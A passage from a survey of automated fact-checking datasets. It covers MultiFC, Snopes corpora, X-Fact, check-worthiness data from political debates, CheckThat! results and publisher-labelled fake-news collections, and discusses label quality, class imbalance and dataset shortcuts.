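How the model used the search results mattered more. A model that read only the claim scored 0.253, and one that weighted all ten snippets equally scored 0.248. The best design compared the claim's vector with each snippet's vector to calculate a weight for each snippet. It scored 0.441, although it had to learn the weights from the verdicts alone. Adding the speaker, topic tags and linked names raised this to 0.492, but adding only the speaker's name lowered the score slightly.

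### What the average hides

The results for single sites range from perfect to almost worthless. The last column below gives the highest macro F1 that a program could approach by always giving the same answer:

| Site | Claims | Labels | Macro F1 | Limit for a constant answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio New Zealand | 21 | 2 | 1.000 | 0.50 |
| HuffPost Canada | 34 | 3 | 1.000 | 0.33 |
| Hoax-Slayer | 1,310 | 7 | 0.549 | 0.14 |
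| Gossip Cop | 2,943 | 6 | 0.387 | 0.17 |
| PolitiFact (statements) | 15,390 | 9 | 0.276 | 0.11 |
| Snopes | 6,455 | 12 | 0.097 | 0.08 |
| Truth or Fiction | 3,423 | 27 | 0.046 | 0.04 |

The model had perfect scores on five sites. Augenstein and colleagues found that the wording of claims from these sites often still gave away the verdict, despite the cleaning. The test sets were also tiny, containing a tenth of each site's claims, which for Radio New Zealand means about two. Another of the five sites has 295 claims but only two labels, "rating: false" and "none", so the model only had to detect whether the site had recorded a rating.

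Because the average counts every site equally, these five lift it considerably. The other 21 sites average 0.37.

The labels are part of the problem at the bottom of the table. Truth or Fiction used both "authorship confirmed!" and "confirmed authorship!", as well as "incorrect attribution!" and "inaccurate attribution!". MultiFC treats these synonyms as separate labels, so a model that picks the wrong one gets no credit. Other labels on the same site, such as "virus!" and "grass roots movement!", describe what a message is rather than whether it is true.

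### Three verdicts on one scale

Merging labels by hand would remove the synonyms but create other difficulties. Take three verdicts from MultiFC and the five-point scale that Vlachos and Riedel used:

| Verdict | What the fact-checker found | Nearest point | What the new label loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Distorts the facts" (FactCheck.org) | The speaker used facts in a misleading way | Mostly false, or perhaps half true | The kind of fault. The original verdict also gives no degree, so the mapper has to invent one |
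| "Misattributed" (Snopes) | Somebody else said or wrote it | False | Whether the words themselves are true |
| "Half true" (PolitiFact) | Partly accurate, with important details missing | Half true | Nothing here, but a two-point scale forces a choice |

The label "misattributed" causes the most damage. If a post credits Abraham Lincoln with a correct remark about the American constitution that he never made, the attribution is false but the remark is true. If the dataset records only the remark and labels it "false", a model trained on it learns that a correct statement is wrong.

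Verdicts about authorship don't fit well on a scale of truth. The other large collections mostly leave them out or add a catch-all category.

### Rumours and hoaxes from Snopes

Snopes checks rumours of all kinds, including chain emails, doctored photographs, invented news stories and political gossip. Hanselowski, Stab and colleagues collected 6,422 claims checked by Snopes for *A Richly Annotated Corpus for Different Tasks in Automated Fact-Checking* (2019). The largest of Snopes's categories in the corpus are fake news, political news, politics and "fauxtography", each with roughly 700 to 900 claims.

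Hanselowski and colleagues also collected 16,509 passages quoted in Snopes articles, and 14,296 of the documents they came from. At least six paid online workers read each passage and decided whether it supported the claim, refuted it or did neither. When the researchers split the workers into two groups, the groups' combined answers agreed at a kappa of 0.70. Agreement fell to 0.55 when workers had to pick out the exact sentences that served as evidence.

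Of the passages that took a side, 6,734 supported the claim and 2,266 refuted it, yet only 12% of the claims were true or mostly true. This is because Snopes quotes the sources of a rumour as well as the evidence against it, and 30% of the linked documents came from false-news and satirical sites. One claim was that Fox News would shut down for "routine maintenance" on 21 January 2013. The passage attached to it reads like a joke, but it supports the claim, quoting the channel's president as explaining that nothing would be happening that day that "our viewers want to see".

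Counting supporting and refuting passages is a poor way to reach a verdict on Snopes claims. Across the corpus, the balance between the two kinds of passage had a correlation of only 0.16 with the verdict, where 1 is a perfect match. In FEVER, a claim is true by definition if the Wikipedia evidence supports it, but a system for Snopes claims also has to judge whether a source is trustworthy.

Hanselowski and colleagues reduced the verdicts to supported, refuted and NEI, dropping labels such as "legend", "outdated" and "miscaptioned". They counted "mixture" as NEI, which is questionable because a Snopes writer who rates a claim a mixture usually has enough information and has found that part of it is true and part is false. Their best system had a macro F1 of 0.485, even though it received the sentences that workers had picked out. Systems for FEVER reached about 0.7 at the time.

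A smaller Snopes collection became popular through DeClarE, a system that judges claims from web articles. Popat, Mukherjee and colleagues (2018), in *DeClarE*, used 4,341 Snopes claims, of which 1,164 were true and 3,177 false, and 3,568 from PolitiFact. They counted PolitiFact's "half true" as true and discarded all articles from the two fact-checkers' own sites. These are the macro F1 scores:

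| System | Snopes | PolitiFact |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, claim text only | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| DeClarE, with web articles | 0.79 | 0.68 |

Web articles helped far more with rumours than with political statements. Many pages tend to repeat or debunk a viral rumour, while few may discuss a senator's remark about a bill. The PolitiFact task also has an awkward boundary between the neighbouring ratings "half true" and "mostly false", whereas most Snopes verdicts are plainly true or false.

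### X-Fact and languages other than English

*X-FACT* (Gupta and Srikumar, 2021) contains 31,189 claims in 25 languages, none of them English. In one example, a German website claimed that Muslim prayers are compulsory in Catholic schools, and the German fact-checker Correctiv rated the claim mostly false. In another, the Brazilian politician Henrique Meirelles said that social security took up 57% of the budget, and the fact-checker rated this "exagerado" (exaggerated).

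Gupta and Srikumar translated the fact-checkers' ratings into English and, with advice from the Indian fact-checker Factly, fitted them to a five-point scale plus "unverifiable" and "other". "Exaggerated" became "partly true". This is reasonable, but the new label no longer shows that a claim overstated a figure, since an understatement could have received the same label.

X-Fact started with data from 85 sites but removed 54 because more than 80% of each site's claims had the same label, and it also removed sites with fewer than 60 claims. Its list of sources has 32 sites, so later descriptions of it as a collection from 85 websites, as in *SEEK* (2026), give the number before these cuts.

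The best 2021 model had a macro F1 of 0.42 on new claims from the sites it had trained on, but only about 0.16 on claims from other sites or in other languages. Incomplete evidence was part of the problem. For 100 Hindi claims that Gupta and Srikumar examined, the search snippets were enough to judge 45%, while the full web pages would have been enough for 83%.

The system in *SEEK* divides full pages into coherent passages for newer language models to read. It reached 0.67 on familiar sites and 0.41 on unfamiliar ones. Some of that improvement may come from reading published verdicts. In the paper's worked example, a viral story about a policewoman whose father supposedly drove a rickshaw, the evidence comes from a fact-check of the same story.

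### Why most of the claims are false

Other fact-checkers share PolitiFact's preference for doubtful statements, so their archives contain mostly false claims, though the exact share also depends on what researchers do afterwards. For example, Hansen, Hansen and Chaves Lima (2021), in *Automatic Fake News Detection*, took 5,069 Snopes claims from MultiFC and left out verdicts such as "unproven", "scam" and "misattributed". Their selection has a different balance from the other two Snopes collections:

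| Claims | True or mostly true | False or mostly false | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snopes, as used by Popat and colleagues | 27% | 73% | None |
| Snopes, as used by Hansen and colleagues | 16% | 72% | 12% |
| Snopes, as used by Hanselowski and colleagues | 12% | 51% | 37% |
| X-Fact | 26% | 45% | 29% |

X-Fact looks the least lopsided because Gupta and Srikumar removed the most lopsided sites. They dropped nearly two thirds of the fact-checkers they had collected, which is good evidence that lopsidedness is common.

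In the 2024 version of their guide, Thibault and colleagues report that 17% of claims are true in another Snopes dataset and under 1% in FakeCovid, a collection of fact-checks from the first months of the Covid-19 pandemic. They list X-Fact as 64% true, which can't be right. The share is 26% by the label counts in *SEEK*, or 49% counting partly true claims.

Fact-checked scientific claims are also mostly false. ClaimsKG is a database of tens of thousands of fact-checks from 13 sites. *SciClops* (2021), which presents a tool for checking scientific claims, selected about 4,000 ClaimsKG entries that dealt with science, and 79.8% of those claims were false.

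A system tuned on such data can look far more useful than it would be in ordinary use. Suppose it flags 80% of false claims and wrongly flags 20% of true ones. In an archive of 1,000 claims, 800 of them false, it would flag 680 claims, 640 of them correctly (94%). Among 1,000 ordinary statements, 50 of them false, the same system would flag 230, only 40 of them correctly (17%).

Fact-checkers' choices also change over time. Thibault and colleagues trained a simple classifier on only the dates of X-Fact claims, and it separated true claims from false ones with a macro F1 of 0.63, compared with about 0.50 for guessing. A model that recognises events from a particular month can use this pattern to predict labels without verifying the claims.

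### How often fact-checkers agree

If two organisations gave the same claim opposite verdicts, a combined dataset would contain contradictory training labels. In MultiFC, Augenstein and colleagues found 202 duplicate claims, mostly from different websites, and 69 of them had different labels. They read these cases and found that most of the labels differed little in meaning, such as "not true" on one site and "mostly false" on another.

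A larger comparison had a similar result. *"Fact-checking" fact checkers* (Lee, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) compared Snopes and PolitiFact verdicts on 749 matching claims and found only one conflict after adjusting for minor differences between the rating scales. But *Checking how fact-checkers check* (Chloe Lim, 2018) compared PolitiFact with the Washington Post's Fact Checker and found good agreement on outright falsehoods and obvious truths, and much lower agreement on statements in between.

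These findings are compatible because fact-checkers rarely disagree about whether a claim is basically true or false, but often differ by one step on the rating scale, and adjusting for minor differences removes those disagreements. Labels from several organisations are therefore safer to combine with two or three categories than with six. The high agreement may slightly overstate how often fact-checkers would agree independently, because whoever checks a claim second can read the first article.

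### Whether models compare the claim with the evidence

A fact-checking model should need both the claim and the evidence. Hansen and colleagues tested this by training models on the claim alone, on the ten search snippets alone, and on both. They used the Snopes selection described above and 13,581 PolitiFact claims, and removed search results from the site that had checked the claim. The results for BERT, a language model that they trained on each set, were:

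| Input | Snopes accuracy | Snopes macro F1 | PolitiFact accuracy | PolitiFact macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 0.533 | 0.312 | 0.275 | 0.282 |
| Snippets only | 0.531 | 0.321 | 0.351 | 0.359 |
| Both | 0.556 | 0.313 | 0.285 | 0.292 |

On PolitiFact, BERT did clearly better when it saw only the search snippets and not the claim it was judging. Hansen and colleagues conclude that the snippets alone help predict the verdict, and that earlier improvements from adding evidence don't prove that models reason about it. They point out that "the earth is round" and "the earth is flat" could bring up the same search results, in which case a model that reads only the results would have to give both claims the same verdict.

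The Snopes results are less striking. BERT and the two simpler models were all most accurate with both inputs. Always answering "false" would be right 64% of the time, more often than any of the BERT models, though its macro F1 would be only 0.16.

Snippets also depend on the claim. A search engine returns pages that share words with the query, so a model can often work out roughly what the claim was from the snippets. The experiment shows that models can do without comparing the claim with the evidence, but it doesn't identify the signal they use instead. That signal may come from other fact-checkers' pages, because Hansen and colleagues removed only the site where each claim came from.

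They also removed snippets one at a time from the models trained on both inputs. The simpler models quickly got worse, but BERT's performance hardly changed, so it had been relying mainly on the claim. Gupta and Srikumar found something similar in X-Fact when they trained a model with random snippets instead of relevant ones. Its macro F1 was 0.375, compared with 0.389 for the model with real search results and 0.382 for a model that saw only the claim. In both datasets, a model could get most of its score without checking the claim against the snippets.

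### The supply of new claims

Many newer collections depend on ClaimReview, a set of tags that fact-checkers add to their web pages so that search engines can read the claim, the verdict and the author. The tags also make fact-checks much easier to collect. *Crowdsourced Fact-Checking at Twitter* (2022) uses 76,769 fact-checks in this format and reduces their verdicts to five. Gupta and Srikumar found many of their claims through Google's Fact Check Explorer, a search engine for fact-checks.

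The tags don't make a claim understandable on its own, however. *Trusted Source Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023) cites a MultiFC claim about a video in which a jet of water knocks a child over. Nobody can judge this claim without the video, which isn't in the dataset. The paper filters out claims about images and video, questions, unattributed quotations and sentences with unexplained pronouns, leaving 20,871 claims in English.

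Two decisions in 2025 put this supply at risk, though neither removes existing fact-checks. In January, Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States, which paid outside organisations to check posts on Facebook and Instagram. This takes income from American fact-checkers. In June, Google announced that it would stop showing ClaimReview information in its search results, which gives publishers less reason to add ClaimReview tags.

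Earlier projects collected claims without them and left out some sites. Augenstein and colleagues gave up on ten sites, including those of the Associated Press and the American broadcaster NPR, mostly because the pages had no consistent labels or no clearly stated claim. Gupta and Srikumar left out the French news agency AFP, a major fact-checker in several languages, because their tools couldn't extract data from its pages and its ratings were often whole sentences.

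Without the suspect posts that Facebook supplied, American fact-checking archives may also come to contain fewer viral falsehoods and a larger share of politicians' statements. The balance of true and false claims would then differ from that in training data from 2021.

Many existing datasets also lose evidence over time, because they store some of it as web addresses that can stop working. About four years after MultiFC's release, 58% of its addresses no longer worked, according to *Give Me More Details* (2023).

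## Sentences from debates and speeches

A debate transcript contains everything the candidates said, including greetings, promises, insults and unfinished thoughts, whereas the archives of PolitiFact, Snopes and other fact-checkers contain only statements that somebody chose to check. The transcripts of the four televised debates of the 2016 American general election contain 5,415 sentences. Researchers have therefore used transcripts mostly to study check-worthiness, which means whether a sentence deserves a fact-checker's time. Check-worthiness doesn't depend on whether the sentence is true.

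Few debate datasets have veracity labels, because verdicts take a long time to reach. A reader can decide in seconds whether a sentence seems worth checking. A journalist can take anywhere from a day to two weeks to determine whether a difficult claim is true, as Shaar, Alam and colleagues note in *The Role of Context in Detecting Previously Fact-Checked Claims* (2021). Researchers who want verdicts on debate claims usually get them from fact-checking organisations, most of which check only a few dozen sentences per debate.

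### ClaimBuster

Arslan, Hassan and colleagues (2020), in *A Benchmark Dataset of Check-worthy Factual Claims*, took their sentences from all 33 general-election presidential debates between 1960 and 2016. They kept only what the candidates said and dropped 2,789 sentences of fewer than five words, which left 23,533. Annotators sorted these into three classes:

| Class | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
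| Non-factual | 66% | "I'm simply not going to do that." |
| Unimportant factual | 10% | "I was Governor of Georgia for four years." |
| Check-worthy factual | 24% | "When they tried to reduce taxes, he voted against that 127 times." |

The two factual classes differ in whether the general public would want to know if the sentence is true. The training material tells annotators that people would not care to check "this is a nation of immigrants", but would care whether the country was in its worst financial crisis since the Great Depression. Annotators have to guess what other people would want to know, and reasonable annotators could guess differently.

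Arslan and colleagues recruited 405 paid participants, nine in ten of them students, and trained each one on 40 sentences with explanations to make their judgments more consistent. After that, about one sentence in ten was a hidden test, drawn from 1,032 sentences that three experts had labelled. A correct answer scored −0.2, confusing a check-worthy sentence with a non-factual one scored 2.5, and any other mistake scored 0.7.

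Participants counted as "top-quality" if they had labelled at least 50 sentences and their average score was zero or lower. This rule let a participant get up to 22% of the test sentences wrong if all the mistakes were of the milder kind, but no more than 7% if all were serious. The 101 people who qualified got 5% wrong. A sentence normally got its final label once at least two of them, forming a majority, had chosen that label.

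ClaimBuster's participants labeled one sentence at a time. They could press a button to read the four sentences before it but did so only about 14% of the time, so most labels are judgments of the sentence on its own.

### Nine newsrooms and the same four debates

Another approach is to record which sentences journalists chose to check. *A Context-Aware Approach for Detecting Check-Worthy Claims in Political Debates* (Gencheva, Koychev and colleagues, 2019) does this for the three presidential debates and one vice-presidential debate of 2016. It uses published analyses from nine outlets, including CNN, NPR, PolitiFact and the New York Times, and marks every sentence whose accuracy each outlet commented on.

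The outlets chose 880 of the 5,415 sentences between them, but only one sentence appears on all nine lists. The last column below gives the numbers to expect if each outlet had picked as many sentences as it did, but at random:

| Chosen by | Sentences | Expected at random |
|---|---|---|
| At least one outlet | 880 | About 1,460 |
| At least two | 388 | About 190 |
| At least three | 197 | About 15 |
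| At least five | 57 | Fewer than 1 |
| All nine | 1 | 0 |

The journalists shared an idea of what matters, since they chose some of the same sentences far more often than would happen by chance. But more than half of the 880 sentences were checked by only one outlet. NPR also commented on far more sentences (371) than the Washington Post (95). Gencheva and colleagues explain that each newsroom followed its own editorial line and did not try to be exhaustive.

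This makes "not check-worthy" an unreliable label. In a dataset built only from the Washington Post's choices, 785 sentences that another newsroom, such as NPR, had thought worth checking would count as negatives, and a system would be penalized for flagging them. Some datasets avoid the problem by not labeling importance. PoliClaim, a 2024 collection of speeches by American governors, records only whether a claim is verifiable, according to *Claim Check-Worthiness Detection* (2024).

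Because a yes-or-no label is so uncertain, Gencheva and colleagues had systems rank sentences instead and measured the results with average precision. To calculate it, one goes down the ranked list, notes at each check-worthy sentence what share of the list so far is check-worthy, and averages those shares. If a debate had two check-worthy sentences and a system ranked them first and fourth, the shares would be 1/1 and 2/4, and the average precision would be 0.75. Mean average precision (MAP) averages this score over several debates.

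Their best system had a MAP of 0.427 for predicting whether any outlet would choose a sentence, compared with 0.317 for ClaimBuster's online tool and 0.164 for a random order. Journalists had picked 60% of the 50 sentences it ranked highest in each debate. Predicting a single newsroom's choices is harder. *It Takes Nine to Smell a Rat* (Vasileva, Atanasova and colleagues, 2019) reports a MAP of 0.097 for ABC News with a network trained on that outlet alone. Training one network on all nine outlets together raised this to 0.119 and also improved the results for most of the other outlets.

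### A denial that needs the sentences before it

In the first presidential debate of 2016, Donald Trump said "I did not." Nobody can check that sentence without the two before it, in which Hillary Clinton said "Donald thinks that climate change is a hoax perpetrated by the Chinese" and then "I think it's real". Her second sentence alone isn't enough, because "it" refers to climate change in the first.

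A checker still has to interpret Trump's reply. Clinton had described what he thinks, but "I did not" makes more sense as a denial that he had said it. A standalone version of the claim would be something like "Donald Trump did not say that climate change is a hoax perpetrated by the Chinese", which a checker can test by looking for occasions when he said it.

Vasileva and colleagues list which outlets chose each of these sentences. Six chose Clinton's accusation and five chose Trump's denial, but only three chose both. CNN, the Guardian and FactCheck.org chose only the accusation, while NPR and PolitiFact chose only the denial. Eight of the nine outlets checked this exchange, though no more than six chose any one sentence in it. Counting by sentence makes newsrooms look more divided than they were about which disputes mattered.

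ClaimBuster could not include Trump's denial because, at three words, it is too short. The same length rule would exclude "Murders are up", a checkable claim he made in the same debate.

### CheckThat! 2018

CheckThat! is an annual competition at CLEF, a European conference series on evaluating search and language technology. Its organisers publish a dataset, and teams submit systems for it. The 2018 edition had one task on check-worthiness and another on factuality, both built from five debates and five of Trump's speeches.

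For the check-worthiness task in *Overview of the CLEF-2018 CheckThat! Lab on Automatic Identification and Verification*, Atanasova, Màrquez and colleagues (2018) labelled sentences according to which claims a single organisation, FactCheck.org, had chosen to check. They corrected the sentence boundaries by hand. They also marked every repetition of a selected claim, since fact-checkers usually comment on only one. This gave 282 check-worthy sentences out of 8,946.

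Seven teams took part. The best official entry had a MAP of 0.133, slightly above the 0.120 of a simple baseline that used word sequences. An unofficial entry from a Copenhagen team scored 0.181. These scores are far below the 0.427 for the nine-outlet corpus, but only 3% of the sentences were check-worthy, compared with 16% in that corpus. A random order scored 0.049, and the best official entry beat it by about the same factor as Gencheva's system had beaten random order.

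*Overview of the CLEF-2018 CheckThat! Lab on Automatic Identification and Verification* (Barrón-Cedeño, Elsayed and colleagues) describes a factuality task that is a rare case of debate claims with verdicts. The task used FactCheck.org's verdicts and three labels: true, half-true and false. The English data had 82 claims for training and 139 for testing. Only the Arabic version included another 150 claims, which came from Snopes and had no surrounding debate. *Detecting Deception in Political Debates Using Acoustic and Textual Features* (2019) reports different sizes for the same corpus, with 94 training and 192 test claims.

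Many of the claims made no sense out of context, so the organisers rewrote them. When Clinton praised her husband's record in the 1990s, Trump replied, "Well, he approved NAFTA", meaning the North American Free Trade Agreement. The dataset also includes the rewritten claim, "President Bill Clinton approved NAFTA". The verdict is half-true because Clinton signed the agreement into law, but George H.W. Bush had approved it earlier. The overview names the wrong Bush, while the Copenhagen team's report, included in *Semantic Representation and Inference for NLP* (2021), names the right one.

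The teams used only the rewritten claims and ignored the rest of the debate. That made the task easier than real debate-checking, since people had already worked out who "he" was. Even so, the results were poor. The official measure was mean absolute error, the average distance between the right label and the predicted one, where false is 0, half-true is 1 and true is 2. A lower error is better. The two constant answers in the table follow from the label counts:

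| System | Mean absolute error | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copenhagen | 0.705 | 0.432 | 0.401 |
| Always "half-true" | 0.755 | 0.245 | 0.131 |
| Random labels | 0.835 | 0.360 | 0.357 |
| FACTR | 0.914 | 0.410 | 0.324 |
| UPV-INAOE-Autoritas | 0.950 | 0.389 | 0.261 |
| bigIR | 0.964 | 0.396 | 0.189 |
| Check It Out | 0.964 | 0.396 | 0.189 |
| Always "false" | 0.964 | 0.396 | 0.189 |

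Only Copenhagen beat random labels, and only Copenhagen would have beaten a program that always answered "half-true", which can never be off by more than one step. The last two teams scored exactly the same as a program that always answers "false", so their systems had probably learned only to give that answer from the 82 training claims. Copenhagen had added hundreds of PolitiFact claims to its training data.

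Copenhagen's error was higher on debates (0.810) than on speeches (0.642). Barrón-Cedeño and colleagues suggest that this is because scripted speeches are more focused, or because the web has more evidence about what speakers say in them. They also report that the isolated Snopes claims were easier to verify, with an error of 0.487 for the best Arabic system. But 110 of those 150 claims were false, so always answering "false" would have given a slightly lower error of 0.467.

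### What later editions kept

The competition kept its check-worthiness task but soon moved away from verdicts on debate claims. In 2019, the first task still used debates, but in the second, teams had to find useful web pages for a claim and then use them to judge it. Hasanain, Suwaileh and colleagues (2019) gathered the Arabic data for the second task from scratch, as described in *Overview of the CLEF-2019 Checkthat! LAB*. Few teams attempted the final step of predicting whether a claim was true. According to *Overview of the CLEF-2019 CheckThat!* (2021), there were too few to study whether the web pages helped.

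The 2020 edition turned mainly to tweets. *CheckThat! at CLEF 2020* (Barrón-Cedeño, Elsayed and colleagues, 2020) describes four connected tasks on social media and a fifth on check-worthiness in debates. The 2021 edition used debates for a different task, in which teams had to match 669 debate claims to 19,250 claims that PolitiFact had already checked (*Overview of the CLEF--2021 CheckThat! Lab on Detecting Check-Worthy Claims*, 2021).

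CheckThat! still included a check-worthiness task in 2024, using political debates and tweets in English, Dutch and Arabic. Aarnes, Setty and Galuščáková came first in Arabic and ninth in English, but their scores were significantly lower on the final test than on the development data (*IAI Group at CheckThat! 2024*, 2024). The 2026 tasks include judging claims about numbers and dates, and writing complete fact-checking articles (*The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab*, 2026).

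### Matching debate lines to earlier fact-checks

Politicians repeat themselves, so debates are a natural place to try the matching method that Vlachos and Riedel listed in 2014. Shaar, Babulkov and colleagues (2020), in *That is a Known Lie*, collected 16,636 claims that PolitiFact had checked. They then collected 768 pairs of a spoken sentence and a checked claim from PolitiFact's reports on debates and speeches from 2012 to 2019, in which journalists often link a politician's sentence to an earlier fact-check. The paper reports 78 events, but the group's later papers report 70.

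PolitiFact's journalists linked some sentences to claims with almost identical wording and others to claims that share few words with them. For example, they linked "Hillary wants to give amnesty" to a claim that Clinton "wants to have open borders". In a sample of 100 sentence-claim pairs, simple text comparison would have failed for 48.

A standard keyword search over PolitiFact's articles ranked a correct match first for 49% of the test sentences. Combining it with a language model that compares meanings raised this to 54%. The combined search placed a correct match in the top five for 69% of the sentences and had a mean average precision (MAP) of 0.602.

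That score was too high because the researchers had split the sentences at random, so two sentences from one debate, or even two halves of one claim, could be divided between the training and test data. In the 2021 paper on context, Shaar and colleagues removed some false matches, trained on the first 50 events and tested on the last 20. The same system's MAP fell to 0.429.

They also sorted the remaining 695 pairs by how much each sentence depended on the surrounding debate. About 28% of the sentences could not be understood on their own. In one, Trump said of Clinton, "She lied when she said she didn't call it the gold standard". "It" meant the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement he had named shortly before.

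To use the dialogue, the researchers first ran a program that replaces pronouns with the names they refer to. Their system then compared each PolitiFact claim with the sentence itself, the three sentences before it and the one after it. MAP improved for every kind of sentence:

| Kind of sentence | Share of pairs | Sentence alone | With dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stands alone, direct match | 42% | 0.661 | 0.695 |
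| Stands alone, indirect match | 30% | 0.365 | 0.452 |
| One part of a longer claim | 10% | 0.161 | 0.385 |
| Refers back to something earlier | 18% | 0.375 | 0.485 |
| All | 100% | 0.429 | 0.532 |

The gain was largest when speakers spread one claim over several sentences. Giving the system more context from PolitiFact's articles helped much less, probably because journalists write sentences that make sense on their own.

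Matching sentences to earlier fact-checks can settle only a small part of a speech. *Assisting the Human Fact-Checkers* (Shaar, Georgiev and colleagues, 2021) re-examined 5,054 sentences from seven speeches and interviews. Its annotators judged 700 of them possibly worth checking and found that earlier PolitiFact verdicts could settle 125 of those. They may have missed a few, since they looked only at the 15 closest search results for each sentence.

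A fact-check of a related claim is often not enough to verify a sentence. In a 2018 interview, Trump said that the immigration agency was getting members of the MS-13 gang out "by the thousands". PolitiFact had already rated almost the same statement mostly false, and that rating is enough to judge this one. PolitiFact also rated false his claim later that month that he had watched the agency "liberate towns" from the gang, but that rating doesn't show how many members had left.

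Newer language models benefit from matching too, and DeVerna and colleagues argue that developers should make web search give priority to high-quality fact-checks.

### Checking a debate live

A live system has to do everything that the 2018 organisers did by hand. *LiveFC* (V and Setty, 2024) describes one that transcribes the audio, identifies the speaker, rewrites each sentence to stand alone, picks out the check-worthy ones, searches for evidence and labels each claim supported or disputed. Audio may also help pick out check-worthy sentences. *Detecting Check-Worthy Claims in Political Debates, Speeches, and Interviews Using Audio Data* (Ivanov, Koychev and colleagues, 2023) reports a sizable improvement from adding audio to the text when several people were speaking.

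V and Setty tested their system on the June 2024 debate between Joe Biden and Donald Trump. It labelled 691 claims, including all 30 that PolitiFact had checked. Finding all 30 is less impressive when the system labels so many claims, and the researchers acknowledge that some of them are not significant enough to check. On the 30 shared claims, its verdicts matched PolitiFact's with a macro F1 of 0.84, but the paper reports no such comparison for the other 661. The system disputed more than half of the claims it labelled, so an error rate that looks tolerable on 30 claims could lead to many false accusations during a broadcast.

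### Check-worthiness models and language models now

*MultiCW* (Hyben, Kula and colleagues, 2026) compares small models trained to detect check-worthy text with general language models given only instructions. Its dataset has 123,722 texts in 16 languages, half of them check-worthy. The texts are also split evenly between "noisy" text, such as social media posts, and "structured" text in a formal style.

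Among the trained models, mDeBERTa was the most accurate, at 92%. It still scored 87% in four languages that were not in its training data. The best of 15 language models, Nemotron-4 340B, reached 79%. GPT-4.1 scored 65% or 73% depending on how the prompt was worded.

Some of the trained models' advantage may come from how Hyben and colleagues balanced the dataset. They had no formal texts labelled "not check-worthy", so they took all the texts for that category from Wikipedia, reasoning that an encyclopedia contains common knowledge. The formal check-worthy texts came from fact-checks. A trained model could therefore do well by learning to link Wikipedia's style to the "not check-worthy" label, which a language model without training examples could not learn to do. mDeBERTa's accuracy was 97% on formal text and 88% on noisy text, which fits this explanation.

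The noisy half may have a similar problem. For 11 of the 16 languages, the source datasets had no noisy negatives, so the researchers machine-translated English ones. Many of the check-worthy posts in those languages were originals, so a model could learn to tell translated from original text. The trained models did best in Portuguese, French and German, where the noisy negatives are translations, and worst in Arabic, which had plenty of original ones. Hyben and colleagues attribute the differences to how languages express claims, but they did not test whether translation explains them.

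The language models in this comparison are from the generation of GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7, well behind the best systems of late 2026, so the 13-point gap may no longer hold. Stronger models would still face the older difficulty that whether a claim is worth checking depends on who is judging it.

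## News articles labelled by website or by article

Many datasets for fake-news detection contain whole news articles, each with one label, rather than the single sentences supplied by fact-checkers' archives and debate transcripts. Each label is either a publisher label, based on a website's reputation and applied to all its articles without anyone checking them, or an article label, based on a judgment of that particular article.

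NELA-GT, ISOT and FakeNewsCorpus label articles by publisher. So does most of FakeNewsNet, although it is known, like BuzzFeedNews and FA-KES, for labelling articles individually.

| Dataset | Articles | Period | Who labels | Meaning of the worst label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NELA-GT-2018 | 713,534 | February–November 2018 | Eight rating services | The site has a poor rating |
| NELA-GT-2022 | 1,778,361 | 2022 | Media Bias/Fact Check | The site has a poor rating |
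| ISOT | 44,898 | 2016–2017 | PolitiFact and Wikipedia, by flagging sites | The article comes from a flagged site |
| FakeNewsCorpus | 9,408,908 | Unknown | OpenSources, a list of websites | The site has a tag such as "fake" |
| BuzzFeedNews | 1,627 | Seven days in September 2016 | Five journalists | The article's claims are false |
| FakeNewsNet, political part | 1,056 | Not stated | PolitiFact | PolitiFact found the story fake |
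| FakeNewsNet, celebrity part | 22,140 | Not stated | Gossip Cop, for the fake articles | Gossip Cop scored the story below 5 out of 10 |
| FA-KES | 804 | 2011–2018 | A program, using a casualty database | The casualty details don't match the database |

### How a website gets its label

For *NELA-GT-2018*, the first NELA-GT dataset, Nørregaard, Horne and Adali (2019) downloaded new articles from 194 outlets' news feeds twice a day. They then collected ratings of the outlets from eight services. Of the 194 outlets, 154 had a rating from at least one service, and the other 40, including the BBC's British feed, had no label.

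The services measure different things. AllSides and BuzzFeed News classify an outlet's political leaning, and the Pew Research Center surveyed readers to find which groups trust it. Wikipedia lists sites that publish hoaxes "intentionally, but not necessarily solely", so a listed site may also publish accurate articles.

NewsGuard's journalists give sites up to 100 points on nine criteria:

| Criterion | Points |
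|---|---|
| Doesn't repeatedly publish false content | 22 |
| Gathers and presents information responsibly | 18 |
| Regularly corrects errors | 12.5 |
| Handles the difference between news and opinion responsibly | 12.5 |
| Avoids deceptive headlines | 10 |
| Discloses ownership and financing | 7.5 |
| Labels advertising clearly | 7.5 |
| Says who is in charge | 5 |
| Gives information about its writers | 5 |

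NewsGuard's pass mark is 60 points. A site that repeatedly publishes false content but meets every other criterion gets 78 and passes, while a site that fails only on responsible presentation, corrections and opinion gets 57 and fails. The overall rating therefore reflects journalistic standards, and only partly whether a site publishes falsehoods.

Later releases of NELA-GT cover more outlets but use fewer rating services. *NELA-GT-2019* (2020) has 260 outlets and seven services. *NELA-GT-2020* (2021) uses only Media Bias/Fact Check, which the dataset's creators considered the most complete and up-to-date set of openly available ratings; NewsGuard's ratings were no longer free.

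Gruppi, Horne and Adali (2022) again used the same single service for *NELA-GT-2022*. It had rated 337 of their 361 outlets. They grouped its factuality scores into three labels, reliable, mixed and unreliable, and encouraged researchers to compare these with other ratings where possible.

FakeNewsCorpus depends on an older list, OpenSources, which gave each site one to three tags, such as "fake", "clickbait", "junk science" and "hate speech". By early 2019 nobody had updated the list for two years, and many of the sites on it had closed. ISOT's real articles all come from the news agency Reuters, and its fake ones come from sites that PolitiFact or Wikipedia had flagged as unreliable.

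### The case for publisher labels

The main advantages of labelling by website are that it takes less work and covers more articles. An expert may need hours to check one article, while a single site rating labels everything the site publishes. The rating also applies as soon as an article appears, whereas an article's own label can arrive after the story is no longer current. Torabi Asr and Taboada (2019), in *Big Data and quality data for fake news and misinformation detection*, found it hard to compile enough reliably labelled fake articles even by collecting those that fact-checkers had already judged.

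Nørregaard and colleagues add that fact-checkers concentrate on stories that get a lot of attention, often on social media, and so miss much of what people read. For example, the Drudge Report, a site known for mixing accurate and inaccurate material, ranked 41st in the United States by traffic, but only 4% of its visits came from social media links. They also argue that a site can mislead without stating anything false, for example by taking facts out of context, which an article-by-article check for false claims would miss.

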